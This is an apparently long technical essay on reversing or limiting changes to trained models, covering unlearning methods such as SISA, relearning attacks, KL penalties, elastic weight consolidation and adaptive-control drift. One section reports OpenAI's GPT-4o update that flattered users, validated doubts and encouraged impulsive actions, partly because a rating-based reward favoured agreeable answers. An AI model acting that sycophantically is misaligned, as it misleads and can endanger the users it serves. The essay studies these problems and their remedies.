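The paper also reports a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 9.63. This measure is a symmetric variant of KL divergence and, as the paper itself states, cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, so at least one of the reported numbers must be wrong.

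The theoretical argument is weaker than Konduru's term "structurally irreversible" suggests. The paper's lemma states that without the original weights, recovery requires solving a difficult inverse problem and is "not guaranteed". Recovery is still possible in some cases. Maclaurin and colleagues' method recovers the starting weights from the final ones, the training data and a small record of lost digits. If a developer changed the weights by adding random noise from a known seed, they could undo the change almost exactly by generating the same noise again and subtracting it.

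The frozen base is a saved copy, so a fair comparison would also let the developer save the original weights before ordinary fine-tuning. RF would then be 1 for both methods.

Modules still have the practical advantage that one copy of the base model can serve many adapted versions. Each version needs only a small file, so developers can keep all of them. Some developers add the module's numbers into the main weights to make the model run faster. If they then discard the original weights, subtracting the module may not recover them exactly, because of rounding.

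### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

A developer can also return to an earlier model after release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger or impulsive actions.

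OpenAI monitored the update for two days and decided by Sunday 27 April that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

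Choosing which version to restore was easy because the fault appeared soon after a release with a known date, and the previous version had already been in public use. Detecting the fault before release had been harder. The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. If the company had used those tests for bisection, the faulty version would probably have passed.

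In an early explanation, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The rollback worked even though OpenAI did not yet know how much each change had contributed to the problem. It also removed the rest of the update, including changes meant to improve the model's use of memory and more recent data, and it could not undo anything users had already done on the model's advice.

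## Removing one training influence and keeping the rest

Restoring a checkpoint discards everything a model has learned since, but a developer may want to remove the effects of only some of its training. The usual reason is privacy. European Union law lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, and a model trained on that data may have memorised some of it. Other developers want to remove copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge. Researchers call this selective removal machine unlearning. The examples to be removed are the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set.

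### Why an old update cannot simply be subtracted

Later training usually alters the effect of an earlier weight change. A developer who has recorded how one unwanted example changed the weights therefore can't reliably remove its influence by subtracting that change.

In a model with one weight w and the loss w²/2, the curvature is 1 everywhere, so each gradient descent step with a step size of 0.1 multiplies w by 0.9. If the unwanted example moved w by u, then k later steps on other data shrink that effect to 0.9ᵏu. Subtracting all of u after those steps overshoots by (1 − 0.9ᵏ)u.

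| Later steps | Effect of the update that remains | Error after subtracting the whole update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 | 53% | 47% |
| 7 | 48% | 52% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

From the seventh step onwards, doing nothing is better than subtracting the original update. After fifty steps, subtraction replaces a negligible effect with an error almost as large as the update itself.

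The right amount to subtract depends on the curvature. In a direction with no curvature, later steps leave the effect unchanged, so subtracting all of u is correct. Near the ridge of the double well, where the curvature is −1, each step multiplies a small effect by 1.1, so fifty steps would make it 117 times as large. A large network has directions of all these kinds, and their curvature changes as the weights move.

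An update can also determine which valley the weight ends up in. Suppose w is at −0.05 in the double well with h = 0, where training would take it to −1. An unwanted example moves it to 0.05, and later training takes it to 1 instead. Subtracting the example's update of 0.1 then gives 0.9, and further training brings w back to 1.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training involves chance, so different training runs without the forget set can produce different models. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines unlearning in terms of distributions. A procedure is exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained without the forget set. The definition can apply to the weights or only to the outputs. Approximate unlearning requires the two distributions to be close.

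Some approximate methods are certified, which means their developers can prove a limit on the remaining difference. These methods typically add random noise to the weights to mask that difference. A stricter limit requires more noise, which tends to reduce accuracy.

Retraining from scratch on the retain set is an exact form of unlearning, but it takes a lot of compute. It also removes only the influence of the examples in the forget set. If somebody's address is in the forget set but also on a web page in the retain set, the retrained model may still reproduce it.

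### Retraining only the affected part

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) presents SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning by limiting in advance which weights each example can affect. The developer divides the data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each, without sharing gradients between them. Within each shard, the developer trains on one slice of the data, then adds the other slices one at a time, saving the weights before each addition. The developer then combines the finished models' predictions by majority vote.

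To remove an example, the developer finds the model that was trained on it, restores the checkpoint saved before the slice of data containing the example, and repeats the training from there with the example left out. The other models were not trained on the example, so they can stay unchanged.

With 20 shards, a single deletion request affects a twentieth of the training. With 50 slices per shard, removing an example from the last slice means repeating about 4% of that shard's training. For an example in a random slice, the average is about two thirds, because later stages use more data.

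The savings shrink as requests accumulate, since eight random requests affect about seven of 20 shards. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues report that unlearning was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight requests on shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. For 39 requests on ImageNet, unlearning was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy (counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the top five) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a pre-trained network reduced the accuracy loss on such complex tasks to about 2 points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the data used for pre-training.

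The large loss on ImageNet suggests why the method is hard to apply to language models, which benefit from training on large, varied datasets as a whole. Xu and colleagues say that partitioning data this way scales poorly and that most methods used in practice are approximate.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that this kind of scheme is exact, provided that removal requests do not depend on the models already released. People might break this condition by asking for removal because of something a released model revealed about them. The paper shows that choosing the shards independently of one another extends a deletion guarantee to such requests.

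### Rewinding and training again

A developer with an undivided model can restore a checkpoint from before the forget set first appeared and repeat the later training without it. The deletion is exact if the rest of the procedure stays the same. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) aims for exact deletion in language models with billions of weights, using deterministic replay.

The amount of training that must be repeated to remove data depends on when the data first appeared. If training passes once through shuffled data, then on average a single example appears halfway through, and the earliest of nine appears about a tenth of the way through. Removing all nine therefore means repeating about 90% of the run.

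*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) also goes back to an earlier checkpoint and continues training without the forget set. The result is approximate because the checkpoint may already reflect that data. The paper presents the method as certified unlearning for nonconvex losses, the kind neural networks have.

If the loss has a single valley, each step of training without the forget set shrinks the error. Suppose the forget set moves the bottom of the valley from 0.9 to 1, and w has settled at 1. With unit curvature and a step size of 0.1, twenty steps without the forget set move w 88% of the way back to 0.9, and fifty steps move it 99.5% of the way.

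In this example, starting from the final weights would work equally well and wouldn't require a checkpoint. Rewinding has an advantage if the forget set pushed the model into a different valley, because training from a checkpoint saved before that happened can still lead to the original valley. *Descend or Rewind?* (2025) examines both options for stochastic gradient descent.

### Subtracting recorded or estimated updates

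In the method proposed in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020), the developer records which examples were in each training batch and how the batch changed the weights. When asked to remove the influence of certain data, the developer subtracts the weight changes made by every batch that contained it. This also removes what the model learned from the other examples in those batches.

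The subtraction takes almost no computing time but a lot of storage. At four bytes per weight, each recorded batch takes 28 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights. A developer who knows in advance which data might need to be removed can record only the batches that contain it.

Graves and colleagues acknowledge that the result differs from retraining. If a model trains on three batches and the developer subtracts the second update, the third stays the same, even though it would have been different if the model had never trained on the second batch. They recommend some fine-tuning afterwards if many batches are affected. In the one-weight example, fine-tuning would shrink both the error from subtraction and the original effect by 10% per step, so the subtraction would still not help.

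They evaluate the method with attacks that try to detect whether an example was in the training data or to reconstruct what a class looks like. Thudi and colleagues found that resisting the first kind of attack is a poor indicator of closeness to a retrained model. They compared original, retrained and amnesiac versions of image classifiers in 27 training setups. The correlation between the attack's risk score and the distance from the retrained weights was −0.29 on one dataset and −0.02 on another. Distance between weights is also an imperfect measure, since networks with different weights can behave identically.

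Their own method needs the starting weights but no record of updates. They approximate the weights after t steps as

w_t ≈ w₀ − α Σ gᵢ(w₀) + curvature terms,

where gᵢ(w₀) is the gradient that batch i would have had at the starting weights w₀. The order of the batches does not matter in this sum. If an example appeared once in each of m passes through the data, in batches of size b, its share is αm/b times its gradient at w₀. The developer computes that gradient once and adds its share back to the final weights.

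The curvature terms describe how each update changed the gradients after it, which is what makes simple subtraction fail. Even the largest of them include t − 1 products that involve the unwanted example, and each product costs at least as much as a gradient. With one example per batch, computing them would take about as long as retraining, so Thudi and colleagues leave them out. They estimate the resulting error as

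α²σ(t − 1)/2 × ‖w_t − w₀‖,

where σ is the average of the largest curvature at each step and the last factor is the distance the weights have moved.

To reduce this error, Thudi and colleagues add a penalty during training that keeps the weights closer to their starting point. For a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, one setting of the penalty cut the distance between unlearned and retrained weights from 4.35 to 0.57, while accuracy stayed at about 92%. Part of this improvement would occur without any unlearning, because models trained with and without an example stay close together when their weights barely move. The fairest measure would be the share of the original distance that the unlearning correction removes. Thudi and colleagues say their assumptions do not support strict privacy guarantees.

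All these shortcuts have trouble with path dependence. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that if a model was trained in several stages, a method that uses only gradients on the forget set cannot always match retraining unless it takes the order of the stages into account. In the one-weight example, subtracting u is right if the unwanted example came last and almost entirely wrong if it came fifty steps earlier. In the paper's experiments, models went through the same stages in different orders. After unlearning, their loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by over 20% between orders.

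### Subtracting a task vector

A developer may want to remove a skill or habit instead of particular examples. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) proposes doing this with a task vector, which is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. To make a model less toxic, for example, the developer fine-tunes a copy on toxic text and subtracts a multiple of the resulting task vector from the original model's weights.

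Subtracting the full task vector from the fine-tuned copy undoes the update and restores the original model. Subtracting it from the original model instead moves the weights in the opposite direction, to a point that training never visited. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists uses of this second operation against untruthfulness, toxicity, social bias and hallucinations.

The method requires one fine-tuning run and no record of the original training. But it provides no guarantee about the influence of any training example, and the developer has to choose how much to subtract.

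*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measures this trade-off for image models, using vectors transferred from one model to another. Across 240 combinations, subtracting half of the vector lowered accuracy by 23.0 percentage points on the unwanted task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tasks. Subtracting all of it lowered accuracy by 35.2 points on the unwanted task and by 4.5 and 6.7 points on the control tasks. Larger subtractions were no longer selective. Near complete removal, lowering accuracy on the unwanted task by the last eight points also lowered accuracy on a control task by 25 points.

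### Whether unlearned material comes back

Most unlearning methods for language models do not guarantee removal, so researchers test them by briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model to see whether the material returns. In the single-request test on Yi-6B described earlier, unlearning lowered accuracy only modestly. Xu and colleagues also made 100 removal requests in a row, and accuracy on the forget set, which consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code, fell from 78.9% to zero. They used gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the loss on that set.

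They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different amounts of data from three sources. The table gives the accuracy on the forget set afterwards.

| Amount of data, relative to the forget set | Data from the forget set | Data from the retain set | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

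Attempts to recover the material with little or no change to the weights failed. Paraphrased questions, a jailbreak prompt, five worked examples and storing the weights at lower precision all left accuracy at 0.03% or less. A developer who tested only the outputs would have concluded that the data was gone.

But the table doesn't show how much the model still remembered, because a working language model can predict part of an abstract it has never seen. Gradient ascent had probably damaged the model's general ability to predict text, since the same method at a slightly lower learning rate cut accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 6.2%. Fine-tuning on unrelated data may have repaired that ability.

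Stronger unlearning did prevent recovery but ruined the model. When unlearning used five times the learning rate used for the table, fine-tuning on the forget set brought accuracy on it back to only 2.1%, and accuracy on the retain set was 1.8%. A test for whether texts were in the training data was misleading. Its score fell from 70.8 to 26.1 after unlearning and rose to 74.5 after fine-tuning, although the model could still barely predict the text.

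Xu and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity before and after unlearning. A smaller shift predicted better recovery, even among models whose accuracy had collapsed.

Xu and colleagues came closest to lasting, selective removal with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it to only 31.5%. Retain-set accuracy also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%, so the removal was not very selective. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible" because this test used no data from the forget set. In their main experiments, a tenth of that set was enough to restore performance.

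*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found similar weaknesses in newer methods. It tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. After a relearning attack, accuracy rose by 27 percentage points for RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal response to the unwanted material, and by 30 points for a variant of it. Some other models recovered little, but only because their general behaviour had collapsed.

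*BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on one test of forgetting facts about invented authors while keeping other abilities. The method still did worse after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forget set, the data it was meant to remove. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) ran a similar test on Llama 2 and compared the results with a retrained model. With three standard methods, the facts returned quickly. The paper's own method resisted their return better, but not as well as retraining.

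The evidence is mixed on whether training on unrelated data restores lost knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few samples from the forget set or on related subjects fully restored it, but unrelated samples did not. Training on biology also brought back knowledge of cybersecurity. These results may differ from Xu and colleagues' because the models in *Beyond Forgetting* still worked well in general, so unrelated training had less to repair. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes recovery from harmless data to similar sentence structure, which would make "unrelated" hard to define by subject alone.

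### Telling suppression from removal

Knowledge is suppressed if the model does not show it but its weights still contain it, and removed if the weights no longer contain it. Fine-tuning on the forgotten facts themselves can distinguish suppression from removal only if the model relearns them faster than a model that never knew them.

A better test is to fine-tune the model on some of the forgotten facts and then query it on the others. Suppose a model has unlearned 100 random phone numbers, and researchers retrain it on 50 of them. The other 50 can't be inferred from those, so if the model now recalls 30 of them, they must still have been in its weights. Deeb and Roger found in 2024 that held-out facts do return in this kind of test, according to *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026).

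Facts are often easier to infer than phone numbers, so the test also needs a control. *When Forgotten Facts Return* applies the same fine-tuning to a model retrained without the forget set. If the unlearned model recovers more than this control, that is evidence that unlearning left some information behind. The paper tests knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts about people, places and things as lists of numbers and take much less computation to retrain than a large language model.

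A failed attempt at recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because other data or settings might still bring the knowledge back.

### What the final weights can prove

Even a perfect result in these tests would not prove that a model never trained on the forget set. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that different datasets can produce the same weights, and that separate training runs on one dataset can produce different weights. For example, a model that learns only the average of its data ends at 2 whether the data was 1 and 3 or 2 and 2, so nobody can tell from the final value whether it trained on a 3.

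The weights can still provide evidence against a developer's claim that a model was never trained on certain data. If the model completes a secret phone number, that number was almost certainly in its training data. But if it fails to complete the number, the developer might have removed the number from the model, suppressed it or never trained on it.

Bourtoule and colleagues examine the procedure instead. Their evidence of unlearning is a training algorithm that guarantees the right distribution of models if the developer implements it correctly, and they assume the developer is honest. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) addresses auditing for language models.

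An auditor who does not trust the developer would need a record of the data, batch order, random seeds and checkpoints. The auditor could start from one checkpoint, repeat the recorded steps and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. With SISA, only the affected shards need checking. Checking a random tenth of the record would miss a single falsified stretch nine times out of ten, so the auditor should concentrate on the stretches where the forget set originally appeared.

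An honest replay may not match exactly because of rounding differences, so the auditor has to allow a small discrepancy. A dishonest developer could exploit this by naming a different batch with nearly the same gradient as the one used. Depositing a fingerprint of the record with a third party during training would at least prevent the developer from rewriting it after a request arrives.

What an audit can establish also depends on the unlearning procedure. Confirming that a developer retrained a shard without the forget set establishes exact unlearning, but an auditor who confirms every step of gradient ascent still doesn't know whether the knowledge is gone.

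## Limits on drift while learning continues

Retraining, restoring and unlearning all repair a model after it has changed. Developers can also try to stop a model from changing too much while it keeps learning, by choosing a measure of drift and setting a limit on it. A limit on each update guarantees much less than a limit on total drift.

### Limits on each update and limits on the total

Suppose each update may change the distribution of a model's answers by a KL divergence of at most 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of D changes the probability of any outcome by at most √(D/2), which here is about 7.07 percentage points. These limits add up to 99 points over 14 updates and 106 over 15. Since a probability can't change by more than 100 points, the sum no longer limits the total change from the 15th update on.

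Updates that all push in the same direction can come close to this worst case. If a model gives a particular answer half the time, one update within the limit can raise that to 57%, and ten can raise it to 99%.

The KL divergence between a model's starting and current output distributions can exceed the sum of the KL divergences of the individual updates. Suppose the output follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and each update moves the mean by 0.141, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.01 per update. After 100 updates in the same direction, the per-update divergences add up to 1, but the divergence from the starting distribution is about 100. If each update instead moves the mean up or down at random, the divergence from the start averages about 1. Total drift therefore depends on how consistently the updates move in the same direction, which a per-update limit does not control.

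Trust-region methods in reinforcement learning use limits of this kind. Trust region policy optimization, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for the best new policy within a set KL divergence of the current one. A gradient is reliable only near the point where the learner computed it, so the limit keeps each update close to that point. PPO, the algorithm that trained Dohare and colleagues' walking robot, similarly removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one round of updates. Both methods make individual updates safer, but the trusted region moves with the policy, so they don't limit total drift over many updates.

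Steps that shrink over time make a settled learner less likely to leave its basin, as the lock-in bounds showed. But a system that has to keep learning cannot let its steps shrink to almost nothing.

### A pull towards a fixed reference

A limit on the total needs a fixed point to measure from. Let x be the distance from a reference model that never changes. Suppose each update removes a fraction k of that distance and other influences add at most d. Then

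x(n+1) ≤ (1 − k)x(n) + d.

At x = d/k, the pull removes exactly as much as the disturbances can add. A model that starts within this distance therefore stays within it. With d = 0.01 and k = 0.02, the limit is 0.5.

| Updates | Largest possible drift without a pull | Largest possible drift with a 2% pull |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.50 |

These figures assume every disturbance is in the same direction. If the disturbances were random and independent, each adding or subtracting 0.01, the typical drift would be only about 0.05.

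The guarantee fails if the learner's own loss can overpower the pull. In the double well, adding a penalty of (κ/2)(w + 1)² to the loss pulls w toward −1. With κ = 0.1 and h = 0.4, w rests at −0.675 instead of jumping to the right valley, as it would without the penalty. But once h exceeds 0.429, w jumps anyway, and it stays at about 0.89 when h returns to 0. With κ of at least 1, w has only one resting place for each h, so it always returns to −1 when h returns to 0.

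### KL penalties and hard limits

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the model's KL divergence from a reference model. The model that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer's probability can then change by more than a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 0.5 this factor is 7.4, and at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. The limit does not depend on the number of updates. It may still be too weak to be useful, and it holds exactly only if training finds the best model.

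Projection imposes a hard limit on drift. After each update, the training program checks whether the model has left a permitted region and, if so, moves it to the nearest point inside. This is simple if the limit applies to weights, because the program can scale back the change. A limit on KL divergence is harder to enforce, since measuring it requires running both the original and updated models on a set of prompts.

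Both methods lose their advantage if the reference moves. Suppose a developer uses each release as the reference for the next and allows a KL divergence of up to 0.01 between them. Ten releases could then raise an answer's probability from 50% to 99%, just as ten updates could.

### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Limiting KL divergence helps only if the divergence tracks the changes people care about. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested how well it predicts the loss of older abilities. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. Some copies learned from example answers, and others by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved older abilities much better.

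To find out why, they trained small networks to label images of even digits with any even digit and images of odd digits with any odd digit, so the networks could solve the task in many ways. The researchers then measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the networks had learned earlier. A curve based on KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

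Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it strengthens answers the model already gives. Suppose a network is shown an image of a 4, and any even digit counts as correct. It answers "4" 60% of the time, "2" 10% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. Rewarding even answers leads to the nearest correct solution, which is "4" 86% of the time and "2" the rest, at a KL divergence of 0.36 from the original. Training the original network on examples always labeled "2" makes it just as accurate, but the KL divergence is 2.3.

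Shenfeld and colleagues then trained networks on example labels chosen to minimize KL divergence, and these networks forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that, at least in the small networks, closeness to the original matters more than the training method.

The theorem by Shenfeld and colleagues does not cover the version of KL divergence that predicted forgetting best. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and the theorem uses the opposite order. In the small networks, that order predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation. The researchers also say they do not know why a larger KL divergence on the new task disrupts old knowledge, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

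*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. Across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and the drop on other tasks was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. The researchers estimated KL divergence from only 100 examples, which would add noise and weaken the correlation. Even so, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) overstates the relationship when it describes forgetting as directly proportional to KL divergence and cites 0.96, a figure from a curved fit to the small networks. A rising KL divergence is a useful warning, but a low one does not guarantee that a model has kept its abilities.

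### Protecting important weights and choosing the data

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises changes to the weights that mattered for an earlier task. It adds

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

to the loss, where wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the earlier task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities on the earlier task respond to that weight. For small changes, this sum approximates KL divergence, except that it treats each weight separately.

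The two-weight network with output abx shows what this leaves out. Suppose a = 2 and b = 1. With an input of 1 and noise of variance 1 in the output, the Fisher information is 1 for a and 4 for b. Raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.05 changes the output from 2 to 1.995, while raising both by the same amounts changes it to 2.205. The penalty is the same for both changes, although only the second noticeably affects the output.

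Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, compared several ways of limiting drift. They fine-tuned three language models on four harmless datasets, one after another, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the training stages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
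| Random selection of the data | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Separate directions for each task (O-LoRA) | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Examples with moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The last row shows Bach and colleagues' own method. For each batch, it discards examples with unusually high or low loss, computes a gradient for each remaining example, and trains on the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest in size to the median. The extra gradients increase computation by 51%. In the d/k result, this method corresponds to a smaller d with no pull k, so it can slow drift but doesn't limit the total.

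Large gradients came mostly from tasks with very short answers, where the original model would have written a longer reply. Capping these gradients helped much less than leaving out the examples that produced them (31.2% on Qwen2.5-7B), so the size of the updates cannot be the whole cause. Rao and colleagues also found that the length of training answers affected how durable a realignment was.

KL penalties may still be able to protect safety, despite the poor result here. Their effect depends on β and on the prompts used to compute them, and a penalty computed on mathematics problems does little to constrain replies to harmful requests. The averages are also uncertain. For the moderate-gradient method on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the standard deviation was 17.3 points, partly because the success rate changed from one stage of training to the next.

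In this test, elastic weight consolidation scored slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on LLaMA-3.1-8B, although Bach and colleagues write that it notably worsened the model's safety. It scored worse on a second, broader set of attacks (31.0% against 27.8%), but with a standard deviation of 6.7 points.

When Bach and colleagues took the more cautious approach of selecting the smallest gradients instead of moderate ones, the success rate of harmful requests on Qwen3-4B halved to 3.0%, but average performance on the new tasks fell from 58.1% to 56.3%.

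### Drift and bursts in adaptive control

Control engineers had met the same problem decades earlier. An adaptive controller, such as one that flies an aircraft, estimates how the system it controls responds while steering it. In the 1980s, engineers found that these estimates could drift for a long time while the errors looked small, and then the system could suddenly malfunction.

Take a controller that has to keep a quantity y at zero, where

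y(t+1) = ay(t) + u(t) + d.

The controller chooses u without being given a, and its model leaves out the constant disturbance d. It keeps an estimate â of a and sets u = −ây, which would bring y to zero in one step if â equaled a and d were zero. After each step it adds γ × y × (prediction error) to â, which is gradient descent on the squared error. The controller always predicts that the next y will be zero, so the prediction error equals the next y.

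Suppose d and γ are both 0.1 and â starts out correct. The disturbance keeps y slightly positive, so every update raises â a little. After about 2,300 steps, â is too high by 1, but y has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05, so anyone who watched only the errors would think the controller was improving.

If â is too high by z, each step multiplies any small deviation in y by −z, so the system becomes unstable once z exceeds 1. The deviations then grow and y alternates in sign, which makes the updates lower â until the swings die away. After that, â resumes its slow climb. Brian Anderson described such bursts in 1985. In the same year, Rohrs and colleagues showed in simulations that standard adaptive controllers could become unstable if the real system had fast dynamics missing from the designers' model. Existing stability proofs had assumed that the model was complete.

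*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains that bursts can occur when there are disturbances but no persistent excitation. Excitation is persistent if the signals keep varying enough to determine every parameter. In the example, y hardly varies, so the controller cannot distinguish the disturbance from an error in â.

If the controller adds a known test signal to u, randomly +0.3 or −0.3, its estimate settles only about 0.09 too high and there are no bursts. However, the typical size of y triples, because the controller now disturbs the system it is supposed to keep still. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is to keep mixing in training examples that exercise its older abilities, which takes up training time.

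### What the engineering remedies cost

A dead zone switches off learning when errors are small. In *Adaptive Control* (2024), the controller updates its estimates only if the error exceeds Δ, an assumed upper limit on the disturbance. In the example, the estimate never starts to drift with Δ = 0.1. With Δ = 0.07, it stops drifting when it is 0.43 too high, which is still safe. With Δ = 0.04, it drifts past the point where bursts begin. Designers therefore need a good idea of how large the disturbances are, and have to accept that the controller won't correct errors smaller than Δ.

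Projection keeps the estimates inside a range chosen in advance. If a is 0.5, keeping â between 0 and 1.4 prevents bursts, but keeping it between 0 and 2 does not. The designer has to know that the range contains the correct value and that every value in it is safe. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) shows how to add both a dead zone and known parameter limits to a controller for nonlinear systems.

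Sigma-modification, which Ioannou and Kokotovic introduced, shrinks an adaptive controller's parameter estimates slightly at every step. It corresponds to weight decay if the estimates shrink towards zero, and to a penalty for moving away from a reference model if they shrink towards another chosen value. Engineers use it to keep the estimates bounded. In the simulation in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024), the controller performed very well without it, but its estimates grew without limit under a persistent disturbance.

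The shrinking also erases correct estimates. Suppose a is 1.2, there is no lasting disturbance, and â starts out correct but shrinks by 0.1% per step. While y stays near zero, no errors counteract the shrinking. After about 1,800 steps, â has fallen to 0.2, too low to control the system, and y begins to grow. The errors push â back up, but y eventually settles about 0.045 away from zero, so the shrinking has created a permanent error.

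The size of this error depends on a, which the designer does not know. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) identifies the same weakness, as well as poor behaviour before the system settles. Sigma-modification also does not always prevent bursts. *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (2025) cites Hsu and Costa's study of bursting in systems that use it.

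A refinement called e-modification makes the shrinking proportional to the size of the error, so the shrinking fades as the error approaches zero. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes all four remedies for neural network controllers, whose weights can drift to very large values without persistent excitation.

### Where the limits fail

Behaviour can stay bounded even when weights do not, and bounding the weights does not always keep behaviour steady. In a simulation in *Adaptive observer and control of spatiotemporal delayed neural fields* (2023), a constant disturbance made the error in the controller's estimates grow without limit, but the control signal stayed bounded. In the projection example, an estimate confined to between 0 and 2 can still produce bursts.

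Small changes to weights can also compound. If a signal passes through ten layers that each multiply it by 1, raising every multiplier by 5% raises the output by 63%. Peng and colleagues (2024), cited by Bach and colleagues, found that language models stay safe within a region around their original weights but abruptly become unsafe at its edge. A limit that allows weight changes slightly beyond that region may therefore give little protection.

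A limit on average KL divergence constrains behaviour directly, but it can miss rare and serious changes. Suppose that on one prompt in 100,000, the probability of a harmful answer rises from 0.01% to 99%, while nothing else changes. The KL divergence on that prompt is about 9.1, but the average over all prompts is only 0.00009. With a limit of 0.01, the same change could occur on about one prompt in 900 without exceeding it.

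The same limit can also block corrections that developers want, because it restricts distance from the reference whether a change is harmful or useful. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 90% takes a KL divergence of about 3.8. If more than about one in 380 prompts needs such a correction, the model cannot make them all while keeping its average divergence within 0.01.

Limiting the KL divergence on every prompt would rule out hidden changes, but it would also prevent developers from correcting known mistakes, and nobody can test every prompt. Developers could leave those mistakes out of the measurement or correct the reference model itself, but either way, someone has to decide which changes are improvements.

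### Rules that define permitted change in advance

Regulators of medical devices already require manufacturers to make such decisions before a device changes. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new approval or clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, U.S. law has exempted changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews with the original device. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so the manufacturer should have an acceptable version to return to.

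FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the August 2025 version of the guidance, recommends that a plan describe each modification, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. Officials described the same three parts in a webinar on FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). For devices that update themselves automatically, they also suggested guardrails that define the range of possible updates.

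The FDA's example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster if sensitivity (the share of lesions it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. The manufacturer may release a version that is 20% faster and performs as well as the original. It must make a new submission before changing the dose of the imaging drug, because the plan does not cover that change.

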